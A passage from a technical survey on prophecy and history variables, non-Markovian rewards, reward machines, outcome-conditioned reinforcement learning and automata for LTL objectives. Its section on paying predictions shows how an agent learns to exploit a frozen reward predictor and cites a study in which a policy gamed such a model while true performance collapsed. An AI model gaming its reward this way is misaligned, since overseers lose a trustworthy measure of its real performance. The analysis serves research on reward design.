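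One can check such a requirement by solving a game between two players. The refuter builds the first trace one step at a time, and the verifier extends the second trace after each step. The verifier wins if the two infinite traces together meet the requirement. If the verifier has a winning strategy, the requirement holds, because the strategy produces a suitable second trace for every first trace. For implementation, a forward simulation gives the verifier a winning strategy if S₂ has no supplementary property.

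But the verifier may lose even though the requirement holds. Beutner and Finkbeiner give the example of a system in which *a* can be true or false at each step. The requirement is that, infinitely often, the current value of *a* on the second trace equals the next value of *a* on the first. Given the complete first trace, shifting it by one step gives a second trace that works. In the game, however, the verifier must choose a value before the refuter's next move, and the refuter can always choose the opposite.

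A prophecy gives the verifier the missing information, which in this example is, at each step, whether *a* will be true next. To implement this, Beutner and Finkbeiner add a label to the first trace and let the refuter set it. They also weaken the requirement so that the verifier wins if the label is ever wrong. These changes don't affect whether the requirement holds, because "for every trace" covers all ways of setting the label, including the correct one. The verifier can now win by copying the value the label predicts, because the values match if the label is always correct and the verifier wins if it is ever wrong.

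The announcement is legitimate because the refuter is an imaginary opponent who controls the whole first trace. In the coin example, no one controls the client's fair bit, so no one can commit to its value before the client draws it.

How far ahead the verifier must look depends on the requirement. In the example above, one step is enough. Winter and Zimmermann also consider the requirement that *p* hold at the first step of the second trace if and only if it ever holds on the first trace. A single true-or-false announcement at the start lets the verifier win. Without it, no finite delay is enough, because *p* may first hold arbitrarily late.

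*Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) proves that prophecies make the game complete. If a finite-state system satisfies a "for every … there is" requirement in HyperLTL, some finite set of prophecies lets the verifier win. Each prophecy is ω-regular, meaning a Büchi automaton can check it. The prophecies indicate which of the verifier's possible moves is best, given the refuter's future moves. The proof also provides an algorithm for constructing the prophecies, whereas the completeness proofs for refinement mappings give no method for finding the mapping.

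If the requirement begins with "there is", the verifier can have too much information. For example, the requirement might be that there is a first trace such that, for every second trace, *a* at step 3 of the first equals *a* at step 2 of the second. This is false because, once the first trace is fixed, the second can have the opposite value at step 2. But in a step-by-step game, the verifier could see step 2 of the second trace before choosing step 3 of the first, and would win even though the requirement is false.

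In 2025, Beutner and Finkbeiner solved this problem by assigning a separate player to each trace and letting each player see only its own trace and those that the requirement introduces earlier. In the example, the player who builds the first trace sees nothing of the second and can no longer win. If the players who build the "there is" traces win, the requirement holds, whatever the order of "for every" and "there is". A player may receive prophecies only about traces it can see, because a prophecy about any other trace would reveal choices on which its own trace must not depend.

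Beutner and Finkbeiner conjecture that prophecies also make this extended game complete. Winter and Zimmermann proved completeness for their own game, which covers every ω-regular hyperproperty. To keep the prophecies from revealing too much, their construction has to complement automata, a computationally demanding operation that the game-based method was meant to avoid. It is an open question whether a complete method can avoid complementation.

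### Carrying strategies over to an extended model

History variables cause none of these difficulties. Suppose a designer adds a history variable *h* by Lamport and Merz's recipe. Any strategy for the original model also works in the extended one, because *h* can be computed along the way and never blocks a move. Conversely, if a strategy for the extended model uses *h*, a strategy for the original model can compute the same value from the past. The two models therefore have the same strategies with the same probabilities. Abadi and Lamport's definition also allows a random bit as a history variable, but this adds no new strategies if the scheduler can toss its own coin.

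With a prophecy variable, both translations can fail. If the scheduler has to choose *p* in advance, it loses strategies that react to later events, such as copying *b*. If other participants can read *p*, they gain strategies that the original model doesn't have. For example, a gambler who can read *p* before betting on the late coin always wins.

A result about strategies or probabilities in the extended model therefore needs a separate argument before it applies to the original. One could show that the past already determines the right value of *p*, so that a history variable could replace it. One could also find a forward simulation, even if the original proof used prophecy. Such a simulation exists for the undo example with hidden inputs, because a stuttering variable can replace the prophecy variable there. No such argument exists for the late coin, because its scheduler can achieve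 probabilities that are impossible with the early coin.

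## Using past and future labels as rewards

Auxiliary variables are safe in a proof because the system never reads them. A label that determines a reward, however, influences the agent's behaviour, because a learning agent adjusts its policy to earn more reward. Adding the label may leave the set of possible traces unchanged, but learning from it changes how likely each trace is.

The designer wants this influence if the label concerns the past. If the label concerns the future, the designer also has to decide how to set a reward that depends on something nobody knows yet.

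### Rewards for what has happened

A robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it. The reward then depends on an earlier request as well as on the current state. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) call a model with such rewards a decision process with non-Markovian rewards. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state. The designer lists formulas and gives each a number, and at every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers for the formulas that are true. The formulas use only past operators because, in most contexts, an agent should earn rewards for what has actually happened.

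Similar formulas can create quite different incentives:

| Formula | When it pays |
|---|---|
| *g* | at every step at which *g* holds, so the agent gains by maintaining *g* |
| *g* ∧ ¬Y O *g* | only the first time *g* holds |
| O *g* | at every step from the first time *g* holds |
| *g* ∧ Y (¬*g* S request) | the first time *g* holds after each request |

Standard methods for finding an optimal policy assign a value to each state regardless of how the agent got there, so they do not work directly with these rewards. Bacchus and colleagues convert the model into an ordinary Markov decision process by annotating each state with information about the past. Every transition keeps its probability and leads to exactly one annotated state, and the reward in that state equals the reward for the whole history in the original model. Any policy for the annotated process gives a policy for the original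 with the same expected return.

The annotation is a history variable, although Bacchus and colleagues do not call it that. It always has a next value, as in Lamport and Merz's recipe, so it never blocks a move.

The algorithm works backwards through the formula to find what the annotation must record. For example, *q* ∧ Y Y *p* gives a reward if *q* holds now and *p* held two steps ago. When *q* holds now, the reward depends on whether Y *p* was true at the previous step. Suppose *p* and *q* are the only propositions, so there are four original states, and every state can follow every other. In the two states where *q* is false, the annotation only needs to record whether *p* held one step ago, since this affects the next reward. In the two states where *q* is true, it must also record whether *p* held two steps ago. This makes 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12 annotated states.

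Formulas with a total length of *L* multiply the number of states by at most 2ᴸ. For "*p* held *n* steps ago", the annotation must store the value of *p* at each of the last *n* steps, so there are 2ⁿ possible annotations, or 1,024 for *n* = 10. "*p* has held at some time" needs only one bit.

The transitions of a particular model can make some of this memory unnecessary. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2006), Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues apply the same formula, *q* ∧ Y Y *p*, to a model with four states. The simplest conversion produces eight annotated states. The smallest possible one produces six, because one original state never leads to *q*, so the past no longer matters there. But finding the smallest version can take exponential space, so Thiébaux and colleagues instead build annotated states only as a search for a good policy reaches them.

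### Reward machines

A designer can also describe the memory directly. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) use a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. At each step the machine reads the current label, moves to a new state and outputs a reward.

The coffee task in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* uses a 12 by 9 grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office, and 0 otherwise. The reward machine starts in state *u*₀ and moves to *u*₁ when the agent reaches the coffee machine.

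| Agent's position | Label | Machine state after reading the label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | none | *u*₀ | 0 |
| (3, 6) | coffee | *u*₁ | 0 |
| (4, 6) | none | *u*₁ | 0 |
| (4, 5) | none | *u*₁ | 0 |
| (4, 4) | office | accepting | 1 |

On this route, the agent must go left on its first visit to (4, 6) and down on its second. A deterministic policy that depends only on the position would give the same move both times. If the policy also depends on the machine's state, it can give a different move on each visit. The reward is Markovian on pairs of an environment state and a machine state, so standard learning algorithms apply.

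A reward machine's state is another history variable, since its next value is a function of its current value and the new label. It differs slightly from the history variables that Lamport and Merz use, because it may change on a step that leaves the environment's state unchanged. Such steps already matter in reinforcement learning, since each one discounts later rewards further.

Reward machines can recognize any regular language, including some that LTL cannot express. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of rewarding a sequence of an even number of states, all satisfying *p*. A machine can do this with a bit that flips at every step, like the hidden bit in Wolper's example.

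### When the labels are noisy

Most methods for learning reward machines assume that the agent detects every event correctly. In practice, an agent using a camera may mistake another object for the coffee machine, and a method that treats every detection as correct can learn the wrong reward machine.

Prob-IRM, the method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, uses the probabilities of events. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the robot has just reached the coffee machine, and its detector reports coffee 90% of the time when it has and 10% of the time when it hasn't. After a report of coffee, the two possibilities are equally likely, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. If the agent was sure of *u*₀ before, it should now give *u*₀ and *u*₁ a probability of 1/2 each. This belief is still a function of past observations, even though the event remains uncertain.

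Prob-IRM learns the machine by searching for the candidate with the lowest score, which is the candidate's length plus a penalty for each recorded history it fails to explain. The penalty is larger for histories whose labels are less uncertain. When the agent produces a history that the current machine probably does not accept, Prob-IRM learns a new one. It also uses the belief to give the agent extra rewards for progress. In tests with discrete and continuous environments, Prob-IRM performed about as well as methods with handcrafted reward machines and better than a recurrent neural network, which has to learn its own summary of the past.

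The reward values can also be noisy. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), earlier methods for learning reward machines are fragile under such noise. The paper also cites a proof by Everitt and colleagues that learning is impossible if rewards can be corrupted arbitrarily, so any such method must assume something about the noise.

### Formulas that pay too early

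Thiébaux and colleagues write rewards with future operators and a symbol, $, that means "the agent receives the reward now". The formula G (*p* → $) rewards the agent whenever *p* holds. The formula ¬*p* U (*p* ∧ $) rewards the agent the first time *p* holds (their version of U does not require that *p* ever hold). Both formulas use future operators but give the reward at the moment of the event.

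The formula X *p* → $ gives a reward now if *p* will hold at the next step. Whether a finite sequence deserves a reward depends on how the sequence continues, so the reward label is not causal. Thiébaux and colleagues call the formula reward-unstable for this reason.

Their algorithm reads one state at a time and gives a reward only if the formula would otherwise be false. For X *p* → $, the formula can hold without a reward if *p* is false at the next step, so the algorithm withholds the reward and carries the condition ¬*p* forward. If *p* then holds, the agent should already have received the reward. The algorithm could go back and grant it, but Thiébaux and colleagues rule this out for efficiency. Instead, the algorithm reports an error, and the designer has to choose another formula.

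One can often keep the condition and change when the reward is given. The formula G ((*p* ∧ X X *q*) → X X $) gives a reward two steps after *p* if *q* holds then, just as *q* ∧ Y Y *p* does.

None of these works on rewards mentions prophecy variables, so the connection is an inference from the definitions. A prophecy variable would supply the missing value when the reward is given, and the model would exclude every trace in which that value was wrong. Someone training an agent cannot exclude a run because a guess about it was wrong. The designer can instead wait for the true value, reveal it during training, or base the reward on an estimate.

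### Paying once the label is settled

Suppose a request arrives, and the agent can either start serving it or do another job for an immediate reward of 0.5. Serving the request takes ten steps and has a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent receives the reward when it finishes, the reward is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 at the time of the request, so the agent prefers the other job. If the designer waits for the outcome but backdates the reward to the time of the request, it is worth 1 and the agent prefers to serve. The two methods lead to the same choice only if the service takes six steps or fewer, because 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

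The designer could compensate by dividing the late reward by 0.9ᵈ, where *d* is the delay, which a history variable can store. But the required reward grows quickly with the delay. After ten steps the agent would receive about 2.87, which discounts to 1 at the time of the request. After 100 steps it would receive more than 37,000.

Removing the effect of the delay also removes the agent's reason to serve the request quickly. Suppose the agent can earn 0.1 from routine jobs at every step except the one in which it serves the request. If it never serves the request, its return is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Serving at step *n* reduces its return from routine jobs by 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ, and the table adds the reward for service under each scheme.

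| When the agent serves the request | Return if the reward of 1 counts from the request | Return if the reward of 1 arrives with the service |
|---|---|---|
| at once | 1.900 | 1.900 |
| after 10 steps | 1.965 | 1.314 |
| after 50 steps | 1.999 | 1.005 |
| never | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the reward counts from the request, no policy is optimal, because the agent can always improve its return by waiting one more step before serving, but never serving is the worst choice. When the reward arrives with the service, the best policy is to serve at once.

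Backdated rewards also conflict with the usual way of computing values. Bacchus and colleagues give the standard equation, in which the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so only present and future rewards count. A reward dated at the request is already in the past when the agent decides whether to finish the service, so a method based on this equation would give the agent no credit for finishing.

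If a label's value is never settled, the agent never receives the reward or penalty that depends on it. A designer therefore cannot penalize "the request will never be served" or reward "the system will always be safe", although in the second case the designer can instead impose a penalty at the first unsafe step.

A deadline, such as "served within 20 steps", solves this by changing the requirement. Bacchus and colleagues also use deadlines to reward speed. They give reward *r*₁ for achieving the goal within one step of the request, *r*₂ for achieving it within two, and *r*₃ for achieving it within three. An agent that takes one step earns all three rewards, while an agent that takes three steps earns only *r*₃.

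*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) uses runs of a fixed length and a reward that depends on the entire trajectory. For instance, the reward may be 1 if the trajectory satisfies a formula, or the number of times it does so. The objective has no discount factor, so giving the reward at the end does not reduce its value. But one usually cannot split such a reward into amounts that depend only on the current state and action. A reward machine can often supply the missing memory, but one of the paper's examples rewards *n* repetitions of *a* followed by *n* of *b*, and a machine would need a counter with no upper limit to recognize this for every *n*.

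### Showing the true label during training

A designer who trains an agent on recorded runs already knows how each run ended. In a simulator, the designer can make the random draws in advance. Either way, the true label is available during training and could be part of the agent's input.

Suppose an agent chooses one of two doors, and a fair draw then opens one of them. In training, the agent sees a label showing which door will open before it chooses, so it learns to choose that door and its success rate reaches 1. After training, nobody can provide the label, and the success rate is 0.5 whatever the agent does, because the draw does not depend on its choice.

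If the agent could also take a guaranteed reward of 0.7, training with the label would lead it to make the wrong choice. In training, a door is worth 1, so the agent learns to ignore the guaranteed reward. Without the label, a door is worth only 0.5, so the agent should take the 0.7.

*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) describes a similar mistake by a planner that sees future inputs. The planner rejects the first of three items because it expects to get the better of the next two. Suppose the agent may keep one item, and the first is worth 0.6, the second 0.5, and the third 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone who knows all three values in advance can average 0.75 from the last two by taking the third when it is worth 1 and the second otherwise. An agent that must decide on the second before seeing the third can average only 0.5, so it should keep the first.

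Later events can also reveal something hidden about the present. In a football example from *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), a player close to the goal has a 50% chance of scoring because the goalkeeper has a 50% chance of being healthy. The outcome of the shot carries information about the goalkeeper's health, so adding it to the agent's observations changes the estimated value of shooting, even though the player cannot use this information before the shot.

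### Policies conditioned on an outcome

Some widely used methods deliberately train on the outcome. Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict the action in a recorded run from the current state and the return that followed. After training, the user enters the return they want, and the policy picks the actions that usually came before such a return. The policy may not reach the requested return, whereas the returns used in training are true labels about the future of each recorded run.

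Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* how this fails when the outcome depends partly on chance. In their simplest example, each of three actions appears in a third of the recorded runs. One action always returns 1, and the other two are gambles. The first gamble never returns exactly 1. The second returns 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. Two-thirds of the runs that returned 1 therefore used the safe action, and one-third used the second gamble. A policy that imitates these runs has an expected return of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17. More data does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

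Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, such a policy reliably achieves an outcome if and only if the outcome is independent of chance in the environment. More precisely, given the agent's actions, also knowing the outcome must not change the probabilities of the states that follow. The gamble fails this test because it won in every run that returned 1. Success with the two doors also fails, because the chosen door opened in every successful run.

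Their method, ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into groups and labels each run with its group's average return instead of its own return. The groups are chosen so that knowing a run's group does not help predict how the environment will respond to an action. In the gambling example, the groups can be the three actions. The second gamble's label is −2.5 even in the runs where it won, and only the safe action has the label 1. Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a policy conditioned on actual returns and with CQL, which estimates the value of each action. In the table, 1 is the best possible expected return.

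| Task | Conditioned on actual return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Outcome-conditioned policies had done well on earlier tests because most of those environments were deterministic or nearly so, and repeating actions that once led to a high return in such environments tends to lead to it again. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) study a family of these methods in environments with finitely many states. They prove that repeated training finds optimal policies in deterministic environments, and give conditions under which the result is near-optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. But in some environments with more randomness, an arbitrarily small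 change in the transition probabilities can make the policy's success rate jump.

Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exactly imitating a policy's successful runs never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment. In each state, the new policy chooses each action as often as the old policy did in runs that went on to succeed. Actions that make success more likely are overrepresented in those runs, so the new policy chooses them more often.

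The improvement can be tiny, though. Russo notes that the new policy can imitate the actions in lucky runs but "cannot re-create the luck". If one action succeeds with probability 0.495 and another with probability 0.505, a policy that chooses each half the time succeeds with probability 0.5. The better action appears in 50.5% of its successful runs, so imitating those runs raises the success rate only to 0.50005. Always choosing the better action would raise it to 0.505.

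Russo's theorem is compatible with the gambling example because the theorem concerns the success rate and the example concerns the average return. If success means a return of exactly 1, the success rate rises from 1/2 under the original policy to 5/6 under the imitating policy, but this definition leaves out how much the gamble loses when it fails. Russo finds the same danger in counting a run as a success when its return exceeds a threshold. A moderately high threshold can speed up learning, but a very high one favours actions whose results vary widely over actions that are better on average.

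Language models are a special case because the environment adds no randomness when a model writes text. Each new token (a word or part of a word) is just added to the text so far. Imitating the model's successful answers therefore reproduces both its choices and the situations in which it made them.

### Paying a prediction

The designer can also set the agent's reward to the probability that the label will turn out to be true. Let ℓ be the label, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let *q* be the exact probability that ℓ = 1 given everything that has happened so far. For a fixed policy, the average of *q* over all histories equals the average of ℓ. If the label turns out to be true in 90 of 100 runs with the same history, the total reward is 90 whether the agent gets 0.9 in every run or 1 in each of those 90 runs.

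Replacing one reward of ℓ with *q* therefore leaves the expected undiscounted return unchanged, and so does replacing any finite number of such rewards. With discounting, *q* has the same expected value as the true label given as a reward at the same step, but usually not the same as the label given later, once it is determined.

This equality holds only while the policy stays fixed, and the purpose of a reward is to change the policy. Suppose an agent borrows a tool and receives a reward based on the label "the tool will be returned". The agent has returned 90% of the tools it borrowed in the past, so a predictor trained on that record gives a reward of 0.9. The designer then freezes the predictor. Returning the tool lowers the agent's total reward by 0.2.

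| Agent's choice | Frozen prediction minus cost | True label minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return the tool | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Keep the tool | 0.9 | 0 |

For the old policy, both methods give the same average return, 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.72. But under the frozen prediction, the agent learns to keep every tool, which raises its measured return to 0.9 and lowers its true return to 0.

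Updating the predictor does not solve the problem by itself. When the agent decides what to do with a tool, it has already received the reward for borrowing it, and returning the tool still reduces its reward by 0.2. An agent that considers only later rewards would keep the tool, and as it kept more tools, the predictor's estimate would eventually fall to 0.

The designer can restore the incentive by adding a correction to the reward once the label is settled, equal to the label's true value minus the prediction. An agent that returns the tool then gains another 0.1 and ends with 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An agent that keeps it loses 0.9 and ends with 0, so both totals match the true values. This again requires a deadline, because otherwise an agent that keeps the tool could still return it one day, so the label would never be settled and the agent would never lose the 0.9. Discounting also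 weakens the correction. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a deadline ten steps away, losing 0.9 at the deadline reduces the present value of the agent's reward by only about 0.31, so keeping the tool is still worth about 0.59.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a similar arrangement, although its frozen model predicts rewards rather than future events. The model learned from early data and then stayed fixed while the policy kept training on its predictions. In the worst run, the policy exploited the model's errors, and the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while actual performance collapsed. This happened with only one random seed, so the effect on average performance was small and not statistically significant. Freezing worked well enough where the model had already learned the true reward from the early data. A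 model that kept learning on unchecked data would have been no safer, because it would have learned to predict the bonus that the designers did not want the agent to pursue.

When people rate an AI system's advice before they know how it turns out, the reward also depends on a prediction. In *RLHS* (2025), raters see simulated consequences of the advice before they give feedback. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, systems trained on this feedback were considerably more useful than systems trained on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. The simulated consequences are still predictions, and a simple simulation may miss how events influence each other over a long period.

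## Letting the learning agent make the guess

A designer can let the agent predict the future itself and reward it only if later steps prove the prediction right. The usual method for teaching an agent to satisfy an LTL formula can work this way, although the papers on it describe the prediction as a choice between automaton transitions and do not mention prophecy variables.

### From a formula to a reward

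The construction has three steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that reads the labels of a run one at a time. Most of the methods below use Büchi automata that require infinitely many accepting transitions instead of visits to final states.
2. Run the automaton beside the environment. The agent's state is now a pair of an environment state and an automaton state, and the combined process is the product of the two.
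3. Reward the agent for accepting transitions.

If the automaton is deterministic, its state is a history variable, like the state of a reward machine.

The third step needs care, because the requirement does not depend on how often accepting steps occur. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that always produces an accepting step every ten steps with one that has a probability of 1/2 of accepting at every step and a probability of 1/2 of never accepting. The first policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and the second with probability 1/2. But if each accepting step gives a reward of 1, the second policy has the higher average reward, 0.5 per step compared with 0.1.

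Hahn and colleagues fix this by adding a final state, which the agent tries to reach. After each accepting step, the process moves there with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. A run with infinitely many accepting steps reaches the final state with probability 1, so the first policy now scores 1 and the second 1/2. They prove that if ζ is close enough to 1, every policy that is best at reaching the final state is also best at satisfying the requirement.

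How close ζ must be to 1 depends on the environment, because a run with only finitely many accepting steps can also reach the final state. A run with 20 accepting steps reaches it with probability 1 − ζ²⁰, which exceeds 0.999999 for ζ = 0.5 but is only about 0.002 for ζ = 0.9999. One of their models has one route with many accepting steps and then none, and another with none at first and then infinitely many. With small values of ζ, the learning algorithm could not distinguish the two after 20,000 training runs, so it mixed them and satisfied the requirement half the time. With larger values, it found the right route. They tested 21 models with between 3 and 122 states, and a model checker confirmed the satisfaction probabilities that the algorithm computed.

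### Why the automaton needs choices

No deterministic Büchi automaton can check the requirement "*p* holds forever from some point on", written F G *p*. Deterministic automata with a more complicated acceptance condition, such as Rabin's, can. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs, each consisting of a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, bad transitions occur only finitely often and good ones infinitely often.

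An earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues gave each pair its own reward function, which meant choosing one pair in advance. Hahn and colleagues use a grid of four cells to show how this can lower the agent's probability of success. When the agent leaves the starting cell, chance determines which of two neighbouring cells it enters. The agent must eventually stay in one of the two forever and must never enter the fourth cell. Staying wherever it lands satisfies the requirement with probability 1. But each reward function favours one particular neighbour, so an agent that lands in the other one moves on and risks entering the fourth cell. If both neighbours are equally likely, the agent's probability of success is at most 2/3 under either reward function.

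Nondeterministic Büchi automata keep the simple acceptance condition and can check every ω-regular requirement, including F G *p*. But the right transition to choose, like the right value of a prophecy variable, may depend on the entire trace.

In the product, the agent makes these choices. Each of its actions becomes a pair (*a*, *q*′), where *a* is an ordinary action and *q*′ is a next state that the automaton allows for the current label. The choice of *q*′ does not affect the environment's transition probabilities.

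The product keeps runs in which the agent guesses wrong, but gives no reward for them. An accepting run exists only on a trace that satisfies the requirement, so apart from the error due to ζ, the agent cannot gain reward from a false guess, unlike with the frozen prediction about returning tools. But it can satisfy the requirement and still miss the reward because it guessed wrong.

### A guess that cannot wait

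Suppose either *b* or *c* occurs at step 1, each with probability 1/2, and the requirement is "*b* or *c* at step 1". The requirement holds with probability 1 whatever the agent does. Now suppose the automaton has two transitions at step 0, one to a state that accepts only if *b* comes next and the other to a state that accepts only if *c* comes next.

| Choice at step 0 | If *b* occurs | If *c* occurs | Probability of an accepting run |
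|---|---|---|---|
| Expect *b* | accepts | rejects | 1/2 |
| Expect *c* | rejects | accepts | 1/2 |
| No choice (deterministic automaton) | accepts | accepts | 1 |

The agent is in the same position as the scheduler of the early coin, and choosing at random doesn't help. The automaton causes the loss, not the requirement, because a deterministic automaton for the same requirement can wait until step 1 and accept either label. A translation might produce the guessing automaton from X *b* ∨ X *c* and the deterministic one from X (*b* ∨ *c*), although the two formulas are equivalent.

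If one outcome is more likely, the agent should bet on it. In an example from *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022), the requirement again holds with probability 1, but the best guess succeeds with probability 2/3. Repeated guessing is worse. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes an automaton that accepts every sequence of *a*'s and *b*'s but has to guess each letter in advance. If a fair coin determines the letters, *n* guesses in a row are right with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the probability of an accepting run is 0.

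### A guess that can wait

The standard automaton for F G *p* also has to guess. It starts in a waiting state, where it accepts nothing, and may jump once to a second state. After the jump, it accepts if *p* holds at every later step and rejects as soon as *p* fails.

Suppose *p* is true inside a region and false outside it. A system starts outside the region, enters it with probability 1/2 at each step, and never leaves once inside. The system eventually enters with probability 1, so F G *p* also has probability 1. The table shows what the agent achieves with different rules for jumping.

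| When the agent jumps | Probability of an accepting run |
|---|---|
| At step 0 | 1/2 |
| At step 3, wherever the system is | 15/16 |
| At step 10, wherever the system is | 2047/2048 |
| As soon as the system is inside the region | 1 |
| Never | 0 |

A jump at step 0 succeeds only if the system enters the region at step 1. Waiting a fixed number of steps before jumping improves the odds but doesn't guarantee success. If the agent waits until the system is inside the region, it succeeds with probability 1. It can do this without knowing the future, because the current state shows whether the system is inside. The agent can wait as long as it needs to because this guess, unlike the one between *b* and *c*, has no deadline.

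### History-deterministic and good-for-MDPs automata

Two definitions describe when guessing does no harm. The stricter one, from *Solving Games without Determinization* (Henzinger and Piterman, 2006), is based on a game. An opponent picks labels one at a time, and after each label a player picks the automaton's next state. The player wins if the resulting run is accepting or if the opponent's infinite sequence of labels does not satisfy the requirement. If the player has a winning strategy, past labels are enough to make the right choices on every trace.

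Henzinger and Piterman called such automata "good for games". *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (Abu Radi, Kupferman and Leshkowitz, 2022) uses the newer name "history deterministic" because the property is useful beyond games. The strategy may depend on more than the automaton's current state. For example, in *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025), the player in one example alternates between two transitions each time the run returns to the initial state.

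The automaton for F G *p* is not history-deterministic. The opponent can keep *p* true until the player jumps, make it false once, and then keep it true forever. This sequence satisfies F G *p*, but the run fails when *p* becomes false. If the player never jumps, *p* stays true forever, so the sequence still satisfies F G *p*, but the run is not accepting.

A random environment does not react to the jump in this way, so a weaker condition is enough for reinforcement learning. For a Markov decision process M and an automaton A, let

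- PSem be the highest probability, over all policies for M, that the trace satisfies the requirement;
- PSyn be the highest probability, over all policies for the product of M and A, that the automaton's run is accepting.

PSyn is never greater than PSem, because only a trace that satisfies the requirement has an accepting run. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if PSyn = PSem for every finite Markov decision process. (Their printed product makes the agent choose the automaton's next state before it knows the label the automaton is about to read, which would penalize even deterministic automata. The version by Schewe and colleagues avoids this.)

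| Automaton | History-deterministic? | Good for MDPs? |
|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic automaton | yes | yes |
| One jump for F G *p* | no | yes |
| Early guess between *b* and *c* | no | no |

Every history-deterministic automaton is good for MDPs, since the agent can combine the best policy for the environment with the winning strategy from the game. For F G *p*, Abu Radi and colleagues give a proof that generalizes the example of the region. Take a finite-memory policy that achieves PSem. Under this policy, the environment and the memory form a finite Markov chain. With probability 1, the chain reaches a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that set infinitely often. If *p* holds in all these states, the agent jumps on arrival and the run is accepting. If *p* fails in one of them, *p* fails infinitely often with probability 1, so not jumping does not lower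 the probability of acceptance.

Once the chain has reached such a set, whether *p* will hold forever is determined with probability 1, and the automaton lets the agent wait until then to guess. In a verification game, the opponent could exploit this delay, so the verifier needs a prophecy instead.

Random guessing is enough for some automata. Abu Radi and colleagues consider Büchi automata in which the alternatives at every choice lead to states that accept exactly the same continuations, so a wrong choice never rules out success. If the trace satisfies the requirement, an agent that chooses at random will take accepting transitions infinitely often with probability 1. These automata are therefore good for MDPs.

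History-deterministic Büchi automata can express only the requirements that deterministic ones can, which excludes F G *p*. Büchi automata that are good for MDPs can express every ω-regular requirement. They can also be much smaller than deterministic Büchi automata. Schewe and colleagues construct examples with *n* + 2 states for which every equivalent deterministic Büchi automaton has at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states. But Schewe and colleagues also prove that checking whether a Büchi automaton is good for MDPs is PSPACE-hard, and their procedure takes exponential time, whereas checking whether it is history-deterministic takes polynomial time.

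### Limit-deterministic automata

Designers usually avoid this check by using a translation that guarantees the property. Most such translations produce limit-deterministic Büchi automata, whose states fall into two parts. The automaton starts in the first part, which has no accepting transitions. Once it moves to the second part, it stays there and its transitions are deterministic. The automaton for F G *p* has this form, with one state for waiting and a second part that checks *p*.

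Limit determinism alone is not enough. The automaton that guesses between *b* and *c* is also limit-deterministic, because it makes its only choice at the start. Hahn and colleagues therefore call a limit-deterministic automaton "suitable" if it is also good for MDPs. They note that the usual constructions, including the translation from LTL that Sickert and colleagues published in 2016, produce suitable automata.

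One such construction starts from any nondeterministic Büchi automaton and postpones its choices:

1. In the first part, the new automaton keeps the set of all states that the original could have reached so far. This set is a history variable and requires no guess.
2. At some step, the agent jumps to the second part by selecting a nonempty subset of these states.
3. In the second part, the automaton follows the selected states and records which of their successors it has reached through an accepting transition. When this includes all current states, it counts one accepting step and clears the record.

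If the record fills up infinitely often, then by König's lemma the original automaton has an accepting run. For the guess between *b* and *c*, the first part keeps both possibilities until the label at step 1 eliminates one. The agent can then select the other and succeed with probability 1.

The same approach works for other requirements because a run in a finite Markov decision process eventually settles into a set of states and actions that keep recurring. The first part of the automaton keeps every possibility open, so the agent can wait until the run settles to select the right subset. With an arbitrary nondeterministic automaton, the agent may have to choose earlier.

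Recent work on reinforcement learning still uses these automata. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses Büchi automata that are good for MDPs. An optimal policy on the product needs only the current pair of states, so it needs only finite memory in the original environment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) translates LTL formulas into limit-deterministic automata. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) does the same and represents the jump as a separate transition that reads no label.

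### Finding the right moment to jump

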